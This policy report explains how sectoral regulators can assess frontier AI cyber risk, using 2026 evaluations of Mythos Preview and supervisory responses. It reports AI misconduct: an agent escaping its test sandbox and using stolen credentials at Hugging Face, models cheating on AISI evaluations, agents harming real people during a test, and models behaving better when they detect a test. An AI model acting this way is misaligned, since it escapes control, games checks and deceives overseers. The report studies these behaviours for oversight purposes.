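# How Financial, Health and Energy Regulators Can Quickly Learn to Judge Frontier AI Risk

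## What sectoral supervisors do and why frontier AI strains their expertise

A sectoral supervisor is a public body that oversees the firms in one industry, such as banking, medicines and medical devices, or energy. Its staff know lending, clinical trials or power networks, but far fewer of them know frontier models, the most capable general-purpose AI models at a given time. This shortage matters most in a capability shock, when a new model ability changes a sector's risks faster than the supervisor's normal planning cycle allows for. The supervisor must then judge the danger and tell firms what to do about it before it has specialists of its own.

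Finance had such a shock in spring 2026. On 7 April the AI company Anthropic announced Claude Mythos Preview, a general-purpose model that it had decided not to release publicly. According to the announcement, *Project Glasswing* (2026), the model had found thousands of serious software flaws, including some in every major operating system and web browser. One had been in OpenBSD, an operating system known for its security, for 27 years. Another was in a line of code in video software that automated testing tools had run five million times without detecting the problem. The model could also write exploits, which are working attacks that use a flaw. It combined several flaws in Linux, which runs most of the world's servers, to let an ordinary user take complete control of a machine.

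Anthropic did not train the model mainly for security work, and attributed its cyber ability to general skill at coding and reasoning. *Addressing frontier AI models with cyber capabilities from a financial stability perspective* (2026), a note from the European Systemic Risk Board (ESRB), infers from this that a model deliberately trained to find weaknesses in code could presumably do better still.

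JPMorganChase was the only bank among the named launch partners to which Anthropic gave access. Almost all other banks could not buy or deploy the model, but they were still exposed to the risk because they run the same operating systems, browsers and shared components as everyone else.

### The work of a supervisor

The Federal Reserve's *About Bank Supervision* likens supervisors to referees, who watch the play and give warnings but do not play. Examiners try to understand a bank's main risks and how well its managers control them, and they require corrective action where the managers fall short. They inspect more than 200 institutions in the Cleveland Fed's district alone, according to its *Federal Reserve 101* (2025). Between inspections, supervisors set expectations through letters and guidance, and they demand information, both in regular reports and in response to particular concerns.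 Banks can appeal their examination results, as the Congressional Research Service's *Introduction to Bank Regulation* explains, so examiners must be able to defend their reasoning.

Legislatures pass statutes, and regulators make general rules under them, often after long public consultation. Some supervisors also write rules, but supervision itself deals with one firm at a time. The Regulatory Transparency Project's *Quarles' Conundrum of Bank Supervision* recounts a speech in which Randal Quarles, a former Federal Reserve official in charge of supervision, said that rules serve general aims, while supervision is meant "to generate specific effects for specific institutions." A supervisor that already has the power to make a bank fix weak security therefore does not need a new law when AI makes the weakness more dangerous. When the FCA, the Bank of England and the UK Treasury told firms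 in May 2026 to prepare for frontier AI attacks, they added that they did not intend to introduce new expectations.

Testing AI models is a third job, and in most countries a separate body does it. The UK's AI safety institute, a government technical body called the AI Security Institute (AISI), tested Mythos Preview and reported that the model could carry out multi-stage attacks on vulnerable networks. A bank's supervisor can order the bank to repair its systems, which AISI cannot do, but the supervisor seldom has a laboratory to check AISI's findings. New York is an exception to this division of work. Davis Wright Tremaine's *NYDFS Issues Guidance on Frontier AI Cyber Risks, Heightened Cyber Threat Environments* (2026) notes that amendments to a state AI safety law give New York's financial regulator authority over how large frontier developers govern their risks.

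The main supervisors in the three sectors have quite different powers.

| Sector | Place | Body | Main powers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Finance | UK | Prudential Regulation Authority (part of the Bank of England) | Authorises banks and insurers, sets capital and resilience requirements, can restrict a firm's business |
| Finance | UK | Financial Conduct Authority (FCA) | Oversees conduct in financial firms and markets, can fine firms or withdraw permissions |
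| Finance | US | Federal Reserve, Office of the Comptroller of the Currency, Federal Deposit Insurance Corporation | Each examines banks with particular types of charter and can require corrective action |
| Finance | EU | European Central Bank (ECB) | Directly supervises the euro area's most significant banks, can inspect them and demand remedies |
| Finance | EU | European Systemic Risk Board (ESRB) | Issues warnings and recommendations, has no direct power over individual firms |
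| Health | UK | Medicines and Healthcare products Regulatory Agency | Licenses medicines, polices the market for medical devices, can act against unsafe products |
| Health | England | Care Quality Commission | Registers and inspects hospitals and other care providers, can restrict their services |
| Health | US | Food and Drug Administration | Decides whether medicines and many devices may go on sale, inspects manufacturers |
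| Health | EU | European Medicines Agency | Assesses medicines and advises the European Commission, which grants EU-wide authorisation |
| Health | EU | National device authorities | Watch the device market and oversee the bodies that certify devices |
| Energy | Great Britain | Ofgem | Licenses gas and electricity companies, limits network charges, can fine licence holders |
| Energy | US | Federal Energy Regulatory Commission | Regulates interstate transmission and wholesale power markets, approves mandatory grid reliability standards |
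| Energy | EU | Agency for the Cooperation of Energy Regulators | Coordinates national regulators, which hold most enforcement powers, and settles some cross-border questions |

A bank supervisor deals with the same firms year after year and can ask them for almost any information. A medicines regulator makes many of its most important decisions about a product before any patient receives it, and a different body may inspect the hospital that uses the product. Energy regulators work largely through licences, prices and technical standards. The same news about an AI model therefore reaches officials with different roles and leads them to different decisions.

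Some governments rely on these bodies more than others. *From Turing to Tomorrow* (Ritchie, Anderljung and Rachman, 2025) traces how the UK chose to govern AI at the point of use, through its existing regulators. It also recounts that in 2022, before ChatGPT was released, the Alan Turing Institute, a British research centre, found that these regulators lacked AI expertise, coordinated poorly and were short of resources.

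### AI that firms use and AI that others use against them

Supervisors were studying AI well before Mythos, and much of that work concerned AI inside the firms they oversee. In April 2025 the Bank of England's Financial Policy Committee set out four areas of interest, which Regulation Tomorrow's *Financial Stability in Focus* (2025) summarises. Three were about the financial sector's own use of AI: its use in banks' and insurers' core decisions, its use in financial markets, and the sector's reliance on AI service providers. The fourth was the possibility that AI would make outside attackers more capable.

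An examiner who reviews a bank's use of AI in lending needs to know statistics, some consumer law, and how readily staff defer to a computer's recommendation. Because the bank chose the system, it can produce the paperwork, and the supervisor can tell it to stop using the system. Financial supervisors' work also includes AI trading agents. Insurance Journal's *Bank of England Says It Is Testing AI Risks to Financial System* (2026) described plans to test for "herding", in which many market participants move the same way at once.

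Very little of this expertise carries over to a model like Mythos Preview. The examiner needs to know how attackers find and use flaws, how fast a bank can safely repair its systems, and which models attackers can get hold of. The bank has no paperwork on the model because the model belongs to another company. The developer has that paperwork, and perhaps a government testing body does too. A bank supervisor can't order a criminal to switch the model off, but it can press firms on operational resilience, which is their ability to keep essential services running through disruption and to restore them afterwards.

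Banks are unusually exposed to the outside threat. *A Mythos moment?* (Aldasoro, Auer and colleagues, 2026), a bulletin from the Bank for International Settlements, points to the long chains of software and suppliers on which banks depend. Defenders must protect every system all the time because an attacker needs only one way in. The bulletin estimates that a full attack with Mythos Preview would cost $5,000 to $10,000 in computing at cloud prices, and as little as $50 to $100 with the cheapest models, though the lower figure is the price of an attempt and does not show that a cheap model would succeed. The ESRB adds a risk that no single bank can deal with alone, which is that institutions use much the same technology, so one flaw in a common product could let attackers into many of them together.

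The two kinds of risk can overlap. *When machines attack* (Crisanto, Currat and Yong, 2026) describes an incident from July 2026 in which OpenAI gave an AI agent a set of security exercises with its safeguards off. Instead of solving them, the agent went looking for the answers. It broke out of the test environment through a previously unknown flaw, guessed that the AI platform Hugging Face might hold the solutions, and used stolen credentials to run unauthorised code there. No human attacker had planned this. The incident was both a failure in OpenAI's own use of AI and an intrusion at Hugging Face. A supervisor whose banks are starting to run their own agents will sometimes need specialists in both kinds of risk to work together.

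### Three levels of technical judgment

In either case, a supervisor needs technical judgment, which is the ability to assess a claim about a model, explain what it means for the sector, and defend a decision based on it. At the lowest level of this ability, officials can understand a specialist's briefing. At the next they can challenge it, and at the highest they can produce an independent assessment.

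To understand a briefing on Anthropic's claim that its model had found thousands of software flaws, an official has to know that someone must write an exploit before a flaw can be used in an attack, and that a repair protects nobody until firms install it. A generalist can learn this quickly, and it is enough for deciding whether to pass on a warning, which firms to call first, and whether to remind the industry of existing expectations. Mistakes at this stage are usually easy to correct.

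Challenging the briefing takes more expertise. The security company Palo Alto Networks said that frontier models had matched a year of penetration testing (authorised attempts to break into a system) in under three weeks. Epoch AI's *Are Mythos cyber capabilities overhyped?* raises an objection that would be obvious to a specialist: such reports do not prove a huge jump in the ability to find flaws, because earlier models might have found the same ones. An official with this expertise would ask what the previous model found in the same code for the same money. The evidence for a jump in the ability to exploit flaws is stronger. Crisanto and colleagues cite a test in which Mythos Preview turned 157 of 898 known flaws into working exploits, against 15 for Anthropic's earlier Claude Opus 4.6. This suggests that supervisors should focus less on how many flaws a model finds and more on how long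 a bank takes to repair the ones it already knows about.

Most decisions about a particular firm require this second level. A supervisor that rejects a bank's security plan, sets a deadline for repairs or accepts a developer's word that its safeguards work will have to justify the decision to people who know the subject and may disagree.

An independent assessment means designing or commissioning a test and taking responsibility for the result. Supervisors need one when an error would be serious or hard to reverse and everyone who has tested the system so far has a stake in the outcome. Examples include clearing a medical device that relies on a frontier model, or letting an AI agent operate grid equipment without human approval. A supervisor can rely on another body for this third level. Relying on others for the second level is much harder, because a supervisor that cannot question a specialist's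 report cannot tell whether the report is any good.

### Models change faster than public bodies can hire

Anthropic's staff began using an early version of Mythos Preview on 24 February 2026, according to the model's *System Card* (2026), a technical document that accompanied the official announcement six weeks later. Crisanto and colleagues list the releases that followed. OpenAI released GPT-5.5, which had comparable cyber skills, to the general public on 23 April. On 9 June Anthropic released Claude Fable 5, a public model of the Mythos class with safeguards against misuse. OpenAI had another generation in limited preview by 26 June. By October Anthropic was offering Mythos 5.1 to vetted security professionals.

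Crisanto and colleagues report AISI's estimate that the length of cyber tasks models can reliably complete has been doubling about every 4.7 months. AISI's earlier estimate was eight months. Suppose a supervisor needs nine months from requesting funding for a specialist to that person's first day, including time to get the post approved, advertise it, vet the candidate and wait out a notice period. At the newer rate, models would by then be able to complete tasks nearly four times as long. At the older rate, the tasks would still be more than twice as long.

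Budgets and laws take even longer to change. The European Commission plans to set up an EU capacity for evaluating AI, including its cyber abilities, in 2027. In Britain, a new government promised in 2024 to regulate the developers of the most powerful models by law, but Ritchie and colleagues reported in 2025 that it had not yet done so.

Supervisors can partly escape this because they can write to firms without waiting for legislation. OODA Loop's *Top banking watchdogs issue stark warning over AI-driven cyber attacks* reported that in July 2026 the ECB gave 110 lenders until the end of October to produce a plan against AI-driven attacks. Four months is quick for a supervisor, but model capabilities roughly double in that time. In its letter, the ECB (2026) sensibly avoided tying the demand to any single tool, since a plan against one particular model would have become outdated before the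 deadline. Supervisors already have the authority to act, but they are shorter of people who can evaluate the plans.

Examiners already know much of the work that frontier AI makes more urgent, but they need to understand the models to judge how quickly firms should do it. Crisanto and colleagues argue that frontier AI leaves the foundations of cyber resilience unchanged and mainly raises the speed at which firms must carry out familiar work. That is a reasonable case for relying on existing expertise, though they also call for investment in supervisory expertise. The speed supervisors should demand depends on what the models can do. The ESRB warns that attackers can study a newly released repair to discover the flaw behind it, and that current models can reportedly cut the time from discovery to attack to well under a day. Rushed repairs are also risky. The failure at the security firm CrowdStrike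 in July 2024, which the ESRB cites as a warning of what disruption in underlying software can do, cost Fortune 500 companies an estimated $5 billion or more. An examiner deciding whether a bank must repair a payment system within hours or can take a week for testing has to weigh these two risks, and the right answer changes as the models improve.

A supervisor can get this expertise sooner in three main ways. It can build up its own staff through hiring, training or secondments, which are temporary postings from another organisation, usually with a right to return. It can use a shared technical service, a body whose specialists serve several regulators. An AI safety institute is the most likely candidate for this role. Or it can arrange developer liaison, under which an AI company gives it briefings, documents, model access or incident notices on an ongoing basis.

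## What a supervisor must be able to judge, and how to read a model evaluation

However a supervisor gets its expertise, its specialists will have to read capability evaluations, which are structured tests of what a model can do under stated conditions. To use an evaluation in a decision about a bank, a hospital or a power network, the supervisor must answer five questions. What can the model do? Under what conditions was this demonstrated? Who can obtain the model, and at what cost? Which of the sector's systems are exposed? And what harm follows if the controls on those systems fail?

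The questions are linked, because one reassuring answer can make several alarming ones matter much less. A model that easily breaks into a certain database product is little threat to a bank that does not use the product, or that can rebuild the database in an hour. No single organisation holds all the evidence, and each question is easy to misjudge in a different way.

| Question | Who holds the evidence | What a wrong answer can lead a supervisor to do |
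|---|---|---|
| What can the model do? | The developer, AI safety institutes, academic testers | Leave repair deadlines alone while attacks speed up, or order emergency work against attacks that no model can carry out |
| Under what conditions did someone show this? | Whoever ran the test | Take success on an undefended network as proof that banks will fall, or failure in a short test as proof that they are safe |
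| Who can obtain it, and at what cost? | Developers, cloud companies, security agencies | Relax because one model is restricted when criminals can get its equal elsewhere |
| Which systems are exposed? | Firms and their suppliers | Press every firm equally hard and overlook a supplier they all share |
| What harm follows if controls fail? | Firms, through their recovery tests, and the supervisor's own records | Concentrate on keeping attackers out and neglect how quickly payments or patient records can be restored |

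### What AISI's tests measured

AISI's tests of Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5 in spring 2026 are the best-known evidence on what these models can do, and both the Bank for International Settlements (BIS) and the Bank of England relied on them. AISI used two kinds of test. In the first, a capture-the-flag task, the model must exploit a planted weakness in a system to retrieve a hidden piece of text, the "flag". Each task tests one skill, such as working out what a program does without its source code, and scoring is simple because the model either retrieves the flag or does not.

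AISI has 95 of these tasks at four levels of difficulty, according to Aldasoro and colleagues. Mythos Preview passed 68.6% of the expert tasks and GPT-5.5 passed 71.4%. If a quarter of the tasks were expert ones, the gap would be less than one task. AISI's *Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview’s cyber capabilities* had earlier put Mythos Preview at 73%, so that model's published score changed by more than the gap between the two models. A supervisor should treat them as equally capable on these tasks. The change over time is much more informative, since no model could complete any expert task before April 2025.

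The other kind of test is the cyber range, a simulated computer network in which a model has to carry out a multi-step attack. AISI's range "The Last Ones" imitates a company network, and the attack has 32 steps. The model starts with a foothold inside the network and has to steal passwords from browsers and password stores, move from machine to machine, and finally extract data from a protected database. AISI estimates that a human expert would need about 20 hours.

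In April, Mythos Preview completed the whole attack in 3 of 10 attempts. It completed an average of 22 steps, compared with 16 for Claude Opus 4.6. AISI's *How fast is autonomous AI cyber capability advancing?* reports that a newer version of Mythos Preview, which AISI received later, succeeded in 6 of 10 attempts and GPT-5.5 in 3 of 10. The newer version was also the first model to complete AISI's other range, an attack on a simulated industrial control system.

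Crisanto and colleagues attribute the 3 of 10 result to GPT-5.5-Cyber, but AISI attributes it to GPT-5.5. The difference matters because OpenAI sold GPT-5.5 to the public but offered GPT-5.5-Cyber, a variant that refuses fewer legitimate security requests, only to selected organisations. An official who relied on the wrong label could conclude that criminals had no access to the model that passed the test.

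Ten attempts are too few to rank the models. A common way to express the uncertainty is the 95% Wilson interval, a range of plausible values for the true success rate. If p is the observed rate, n the number of attempts and z = 1.96, the ends of the interval are

(p + z²/2n ± z√(p(1−p)/n + z²/4n²)) / (1 + z²/n)

For 6 successes in 10 this gives about 31% to 83%, and for 3 in 10 about 11% to 60%, so the two ranges overlap heavily. If two equally capable models had nine successes between them, they would show a gap at least this large more than a third of the time. AISI would need about 40 attempts by each model to tell a true success rate of 60% from one of 30% fairly reliably. Aldasoro and colleagues estimate that one full attack with Mythos Preview costs $5,000 to $10,000, so 40 attempts by that model alone would cost $200,000 to $400,000.

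Supervisors usually need to know only whether a model can do this at all, rather than the ranking, and even three successes are enough to show that it can. An attacker can also try more than once. With a 30% chance of success each time, three independent attempts give about a two-in-three chance of at least one success. With an 11% chance each time, ten attempts give about the same result. On a real network, a failed attempt may alert the defenders, which would make the attacker's chances lower than these figures.

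### What the tests left out

"The Last Ones" had no active defenders, little of the security software that companies normally run, and no penalty for actions that would set off an alarm. It also had fewer machines, users and files than a real company. AISI therefore concluded that Mythos Preview could attack small, weakly defended networks once it had access, but could not say whether the model would succeed against well-defended ones.

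Help Net Security's *Testing reveals Claude Mythos’s offensive capabilities and limits* reported this as a finding that the model "can't reliably execute autonomous attacks on hardened networks", but AISI had not tested whether it could. A supervisor that repeated this easy mistake would be telling its best-defended banks that they had been shown to be safe.

Test conditions can also make a model look weaker than it is. AI companies measure computing use in tokens, the small chunks of text that a model reads and writes, and testers normally limit how many a model can use per task. No model completed "The Last Ones" with a limit below 30 million tokens, according to AISI's *More compute, more capability*. Performance was still rising at 100 million tokens, the most AISI allowed. A failed test with a low limit may therefore mean only that the tester stopped too early. Extra computing helps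 most where a model can check its own work, as it can with code. AISI found that every model's performance on a set of health questions levelled off within the usual limit.

*ExploitGym* (Wang, Schiller and colleagues, 2026) tested whether AI agents could turn 898 known, real flaws into working exploits, and Mythos Preview did so for 157. Of the 898 flaws, 520 were in ordinary programs, 185 in the JavaScript engine of Chromium-based browsers and 193 in the core of Linux. For each flaw, the agent received the source code, a description of the flaw and an input that triggers it. It had two hours to build an attack that ran unauthorised code, and a second AI agent checked that the attack used the intended flaw.

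Mythos Preview's success rate was 17%, while GPT-5.5's was 13%, or 120 exploits. Chance is less likely to explain this gap than the one on AISI's range, because there were many more tasks. But Mythos Preview ran inside Anthropic's coding tool and GPT-5.5 inside OpenAI's, so the comparison is between two combinations of model and software. On the Linux flaws, GPT-5.5 did better, with 22 successes to Mythos Preview's 12.

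The agents did not have to find the flaws, and the developers' safeguards against misuse were off. Standard software defences, such as shuffling where a program keeps its data in memory, were also off. The 17% therefore does not measure the chance that Mythos Preview breaks into a bank. When Wang and colleagues switched the software defences on, success fell substantially but not to zero. The result is most relevant to a bank that has left published flaws unrepaired, because an attacker can look those up instead of having to find them.

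A low score needs the same care. Claude Opus 4.7 produced 7 exploits, while its predecessor, Opus 4.6, produced 15. But Opus 4.7 spent an average of 14 minutes on each task, compared with 67 for Opus 4.6, so its lower score may reflect how soon it stopped more than what it could do.

Some models also cheat. In July 2026 AISI reported that it had found cheating in all of its cyber capability evaluations. In one case, AISI had mistakenly set a task with no solution, and the model ran code on an outside service to try to reach the systems running the test. AISI treats its count of such attempts as a minimum because its monitor may miss some. An official who receives a striking score should ask whether anyone read the records of how the model got it.

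### How quickly a result goes out of date

AISI bases its doubling estimates on models' time horizons, the length of task a model can complete with 80% reliability. It defines a task's length as the time a human expert would need. AISI estimated a time horizon of 16 minutes for Claude Sonnet 4.5 on its capture-the-flag suite. It timed experts on just over a third of the tasks and relied on expert estimates for the others.

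If reliable task length doubles every d months, it grows by a factor of 2^(t/d) in t months. AISI's February 2026 estimate of 4.7 months gives growth by a factor of about 2.4 in six months and 5.9 in twelve. The November 2025 estimate of eight months gives factors of about 1.7 and 2.8. If a supervisor approves a one-year security plan designed for models that can handle one-hour tasks, it should expect models to handle tasks of nearly six hours by the end of the year on the newer estimate, and under three hours on the older one.

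Leaving out any single model changes the 4.7-month figure only slightly, to between 4.1 and 5.0 months. Results from METR, a non-profit that runs similar tests on software tasks, imply 4.2 months. But Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5 both performed well above AISI's trend, and AISI did not know whether they were exceptions or the start of a faster trend. The suite was also running out of tasks hard enough to test the strongest models. Only six would take an expert eight hours or more, and Mythos Preview completed all six on every attempt.

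The newest evidence, from July 2026, points to faster growth. AISI had made its earlier estimates with a limit of 2.5 million tokens per task. When it allowed 50 million, the trend for models released over the past year was about 60% steeper. The time horizon at the frontier rose from roughly 2 hours to 14. AISI did not publish a new doubling time. If the time horizon still doubled every 4.7 months at the lower limit, a 60% steeper trend would double it about every 2.9 months, or roughly quadruple it in six months.

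A supervisor can use these figures to decide how often to revisit a judgment, but they are too uncertain to forecast what a model will do on a given date. A conclusion about what attackers can do probably needs review within four or five months, or sooner if a model well above the trend comes out.

### Who can obtain the model, and what an attack costs

Anthropic's restriction covered only its own model, and OpenAI was soon selling GPT-5.5 to the public, which did about as well on the capture-the-flag tasks. A criminal would have had to get past the public version's safeguards, but that is sometimes possible. In June the US government imposed export controls because of a suspected way around Claude Fable 5's safeguards, and lifted them once Anthropic had added a new safeguard.

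Open-weight models, which anyone can download and run, are harder to control because users can remove the safeguards. In July 2026, AISI found that two leading ones, GLM-5.2 and DeepSeek V4-Pro, had similar cyber skills to closed models released four to seven months earlier. For most of 2025 the gap had been six to ten months. Counting four to seven months from April, an open-weight model would match Mythos Preview between August and November 2026, but it could take longer because Mythos Preview was such a large step up. AISI and its US counterpart also found that another open-weight model, Kimi K3, trailed the leading American models.

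The BIS cost estimates assume that a full attack uses about 100 million tokens, the budget that AISI allowed on its range. Aldasoro and colleagues estimate that other leading models, including GPT-5.5, cost $1,000 to $2,000 per attempt, about a fifth of the price of Mythos Preview. Dividing the cost per attempt by the success rate on "The Last Ones" gives a rough price for each completed attack of $8,000 to $17,000 with Mythos Preview and $3,000 to $7,000 with GPT-5.5. GPT-5.5 was therefore probably better value for an attacker, despite its lower score. A model that cost $100 per attempt would match GPT-5.5 even if it succeeded only 3% of the time.

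ExploitGym suggests a much lower price for a single exploit. Wang and colleagues estimate that GPT-5.5 used about $35 of computing per task, which comes to roughly $260 per working exploit once failures are counted. These figures exclude the attacker's other work, such as choosing a target, getting into its network and making money from the result. Even so, computing costs alone will not deter organised criminals, so a supervisor should not count on them as a safeguard.

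### Which systems are exposed, and what harm could follow

A bank should know which software it runs and which of its machines an attacker could reach from the internet, and its suppliers know some of what it doesn't. AISI and AI developers don't have this information. Supervisors have an advantage because they can demand an inventory from each firm and then look for products and suppliers that many firms share.

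Large counts of flaws are a poor substitute for that information. By 22 May 2026, Anthropic said that Mythos Preview had identified 23,019 candidate flaws in open-source software, but someone must confirm that each candidate is a real flaw. When the internet company Cloudflare used the model on its own systems, about 400 of the roughly 2,000 bugs it found were serious. Crisanto and colleagues cite Anthropic's statement that more than 99% of the flaws the model had found were still unrepaired. Until the software's makers release repairs, a bank can only limit access to the affected system or watch it more closely.

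Figures on how attackers get in are more useful to an examiner. Crisanto and colleagues cite Verizon's finding that 31% of breaches now begin with an exploited software flaw, against 13% with stolen credentials. In 2025 organisations fully repaired only 26% of the flaws that the US cybersecurity agency had designated as critical, down from 38% a year earlier. A bank that repairs flaws at that average rate is exposed to much weaker models than Mythos Preview.

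The harm then depends on how far an intruder gets and how quickly the firm recovers. In 2025, criminal attackers took an average of 29 minutes to move from the first machine they entered to others on the network, according to CrowdStrike, a security company, in figures reported by Crisanto and colleagues. A bank that reviews its security alerts once a day would be far too late. A bank's recovery tests should show how long payments would be down and whether it could restore its records from copies the attacker had not touched. Supervisors can also assess what would happen if several banks lost the same service on the same day, which no single bank can see.

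Rushed repairs can also do harm. In a letter to Parliament's Treasury Committee on 9 July 2026, Bank of England governor Andrew Bailey (2026) warned that a much larger flow of newly found flaws could make the rush persistent and increase the risk of errors and outages across connected systems.

### How serious was Mythos?

Some experts concluded from this evidence that AI greatly speeds up attacks. They argued that this speed could let attackers work on a much larger scale, though it could do the same for defenders. Their case grew stronger in July, when OpenAI's test agent escaped into Hugging Face's systems, because this happened on real networks. Crisanto and colleagues call the escape preliminary evidence that abilities seen in controlled tests can also appear outside them, but note that OpenAI had relaxed the safeguards and supplied a lot of computing power.

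Sceptics replied that finding and exploiting a flaw is only one part of an attack. Intruders must still choose a target, keep their access and avoid detection, and most breaches begin with weak authentication or known flaws that nobody has fixed. Some also accused Anthropic of exaggerating the danger to promote its products. By one count, the company used the word "risk" 336 times in 2026, against 30 for OpenAI. That may reflect Anthropic's marketing, but it is irrelevant to AISI's results, which Anthropic did not produce.

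A case from before the release of Mythos Preview partly supports both sides. Between December 2025 and February 2026, a single attacker broke into nine Mexican government agencies and took data on up to 195 million people. According to Crisanto and colleagues, the attacker relied heavily on Claude Code and OpenAI's GPT-4.1 for work that would normally need a team. Yet ordinary measures such as installing software patches, changing passwords and dividing up networks could have dealt with many of the weaknesses involved.

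The two sides mostly accept the same test results but disagree about how well success on an undefended range predicts success against an organisation that is monitoring and actively defending its network. Tests with active defenders would help to settle this, and AISI said in April that it planned to build them. In the meantime, both sides' views support repairing known flaws faster. They differ over more expensive measures. For example, taking a payment system offline at midday to install an urgent repair makes sense only if a fast and capable attacker is likely to strike before the evening.

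Bailey's letter named several factors that limited the danger: success in simulations did not prove that models could beat well-defended targets, the best models still struggled to work reliably and covertly in the real world, they were costly to run at scale, and developers restricted access to the most powerful ones. But it warned that these limits might not last, and told firms not to treat frontier AI as a minor extension of the existing threat.

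By then, cost and restricted access already looked like weak protection, given the BIS estimates and the public sale of GPT-5.5. The difficulty of attacking a defended network without being noticed was a better reason for calm, but AISI had the least evidence about this.

The Bank's Financial Policy Committee used three indicative scenarios to explore how the balance between attackers and defenders might develop. Bailey identified three influences on that balance: how quickly and thoroughly firms improve at finding and fixing flaws, whether new model abilities help attack or defence more, and how soon malicious actors get frontier models. Cyber risk varied across the scenarios, but in all three, frontier AI could materially increase the number of flaws that firms had to assess and repair. Supervisors therefore have a sound reason to press firms on repair and recovery now, without first deciding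 who is right about Mythos.

### When models suspect a test

By December 2026 the spring results described models that were several releases old, and independent evidence on their successors was patchier. Jones (2026) reported in September, in *Anthropic did not submit Mythos 5.1 to UK AI Security Institute*, that Anthropic had released the model without submitting it to AISI, the first time it had bypassed the institute. AISI had also paused its highest-risk cyber tests after AI agents acted against real people outside the exercise during a cyber evaluation in July. It resumed most of its evaluation work only around the start of October, according to AISI's *Building a more secure environment for evaluating dangerous capabilities* (2026).

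Newer models also often suspect that they are being tested. AISI's *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* (2 December 2026) warns that several of the properties that let people oversee AI systems are weakening. The Chinese news site 凤凰网 reported in *AI学会“心算”还能躲监控？* (2026) that Claude Mythos 5.2 considered whether it was being evaluated in 96% of runs in one pre-release test. This figure does not show how often suspicion changed what the model did, because a model can consider the possibility and still behave exactly as before.

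Anthropic's own figures come closer to that. It examined the internal workings of Mythos 5.2 during behavioural audits and judged that the model's awareness of being tested had shaped a substantive choice in 43% of the transcripts, compared with between 32% and 36% for three earlier models. But according to cheema (2026), in the LessWrong forum post *Anthropic should measure the effect of evaluation awareness*, Anthropic gave little indication whether this awareness made the model behave better or worse.

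A small experiment suggests that the effect can be large. *Fable 5.2 is a Step Change in Situational Awareness* (peralice, 2026), another LessWrong post, describes giving Claude Fable 5.2 a task with a tempting dishonest shortcut. The model took the shortcut in 34% of runs, but in only 7% when one added line stated that the environment measured agents' behaviour. The same line barely affected Fable 5.1, which took the shortcut in 57% of runs without it and 53% with it. This result from a single artificial task is tentative, but it shows how a model could look more honest in an audit than in ordinary use.

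This matters less when a model succeeds at a task, because completing a 32-step attack shows that the model can do it, whether or not it took the network to be real. But a model that fails may have held back, and one that behaves well may have done so only because it detected the test. The problem is therefore greatest when a supervisor assesses an AI agent that a bank wants to use, because the main question is how the agent will act when nobody is testing it.

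AISI's researchers ran into the difficulty when they investigated the July incident. In *Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's Behaviour*, Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues (2026) left GPT-6 Astra out of some results because it recognised simulations too often for them to trust the conclusions. They advise evaluators to treat bad behaviour as important evidence even when the model's reasoning shows that it thought the setting was simulated, partly because some models state that they are in a simulation even in real use.

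A supervisor can apply this without a laboratory. It should take misconduct in a test seriously and give good conduct less weight if the model identified the task as a possible test. It can also ask the developer to run the same task with and without a line announcing the test and report both results.

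## How financial supervisors responded to frontier AI in 2026

Financial supervisors had almost none of this evidence when Anthropic announced Mythos Preview on 7 April 2026. Until AISI published its first results six days later, anyone without inside access had to rely on Anthropic's claims about what the model could do. Several supervisors nevertheless contacted their banks before those results came out. Between April and October, financial authorities held meetings, wrote letters, set up task forces and, in a few cases, demanded plans.

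### Britain's argument about readiness

Early in 2026 the UK House of Commons Treasury Committee accused the Bank of England of a "wait and see" approach to AI in financial services. It called for AI-specific stress tests, which simulate a severe shock. It also wanted the Treasury to designate the major AI and cloud companies as critical third parties by the end of the year, so that financial regulators could oversee the services those companies provide to the sector. The critical third parties regime had existed for more than a year, but the Treasury had not designated any companies.

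The Bank replied on 1 April, six days before the Mythos announcement. In *Response to TSC inquiry report on AI in financial services*, its deputy governor, Breeden (2026), rejected the accusation and listed several years of work, including a 2022 discussion paper, principles for managing banks' models in 2023, a regular survey of firms and an AI Consortium of public and private experts. She agreed that stress tests were valuable and wrote that the Bank was adding AI scenarios to its cyber and operational tests.

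Both sides were arguing mainly about AI inside financial firms, and much of the Bank's evidence came from those firms. In a letter to ministers on the same day, Breeden and Woods (2026) reported that most participants in the Bank's roundtables saw no need yet for detailed AI rules. Banks know their own chatbots and credit models well, but they had no special insight into an unreleased model that could attack them. The Bank had done some work on attackers too, supporting a taskforce that published two scenarios in which attackers use new AI technology, so that firms could test their defences.

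The Committee's phrase therefore didn't fairly describe how much work the Bank had done. But a list of activities could not show whether the Bank's staff could judge a model like Mythos Preview. The Committee had a stronger point on critical third parties, since in July Bailey was still telling it to expect designations within days.

### April: who knew about the model

American officials were the first to respond. On 7 April itself, Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent and Federal Reserve chair Jerome Powell called the heads of the biggest US banks to the Treasury. According to Bloomberg's *Bessent Urgently Summons Bank CEOs Over Anthropic’s New AI* (2026), they wanted to make sure the banks knew of the risks from Mythos and similar models and were taking precautions. They could act quickly partly because Anthropic had discussed the model with US officials before the announcement, and partly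 because many of the executives were already in town for a meeting of their trade group.

White House adviser Kevin Hassett confirmed the meeting on television and described it as a briefing on cyber risks, according to Claims Journal's *Bessent, Powell Warned Bank CEOs About Anthropic Model Risks, Sources Say* (2026). The officials were mostly sharing what they knew. They reportedly warned the banks without imposing any new requirement. Three days later, the Bank of Canada met Canada's main lenders.

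Reuters (2026) reported that by 12 April the Bank of England, the FCA and the UK Treasury were in urgent talks with major banks and the National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC), the government's technical authority on cyber security. They worked through the Cross Market Operational Resilience Group (CMORG), which the Bank and the trade body UK Finance co-chair. Computing's *UK regulators set sights on Anthropic’s Mythos* lists eight of the UK's biggest banks, four providers of financial infrastructure and two insurers among CMORG's members. The NCSC contributed threat intelligence and technical expertise, and the firms contributed knowledge of their own systems.

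It is less clear when this led to a briefing for the wider industry. The Next Web's *UK banks get their Mythos briefing within days* predicted one almost immediately. But the CMORG meeting with firms, the NCSC and AISI that Bailey described to the Treasury Committee took place in May, at least 24 days after the announcement. There may have been smaller briefings earlier.

The ECB started with less information, and on 15 April its supervisors were still gathering facts about Anthropic's new model before asking banks how prepared they were, according to Reuters' *ECB to quiz bankers about risks of Anthropic's new AI model* (2026). They planned to ask during their regular conversations with bank staff and had not scheduled a special meeting with top managers (Reuters, *ECB to warn banks about risks from Anthropic AI's new model*, 2026).

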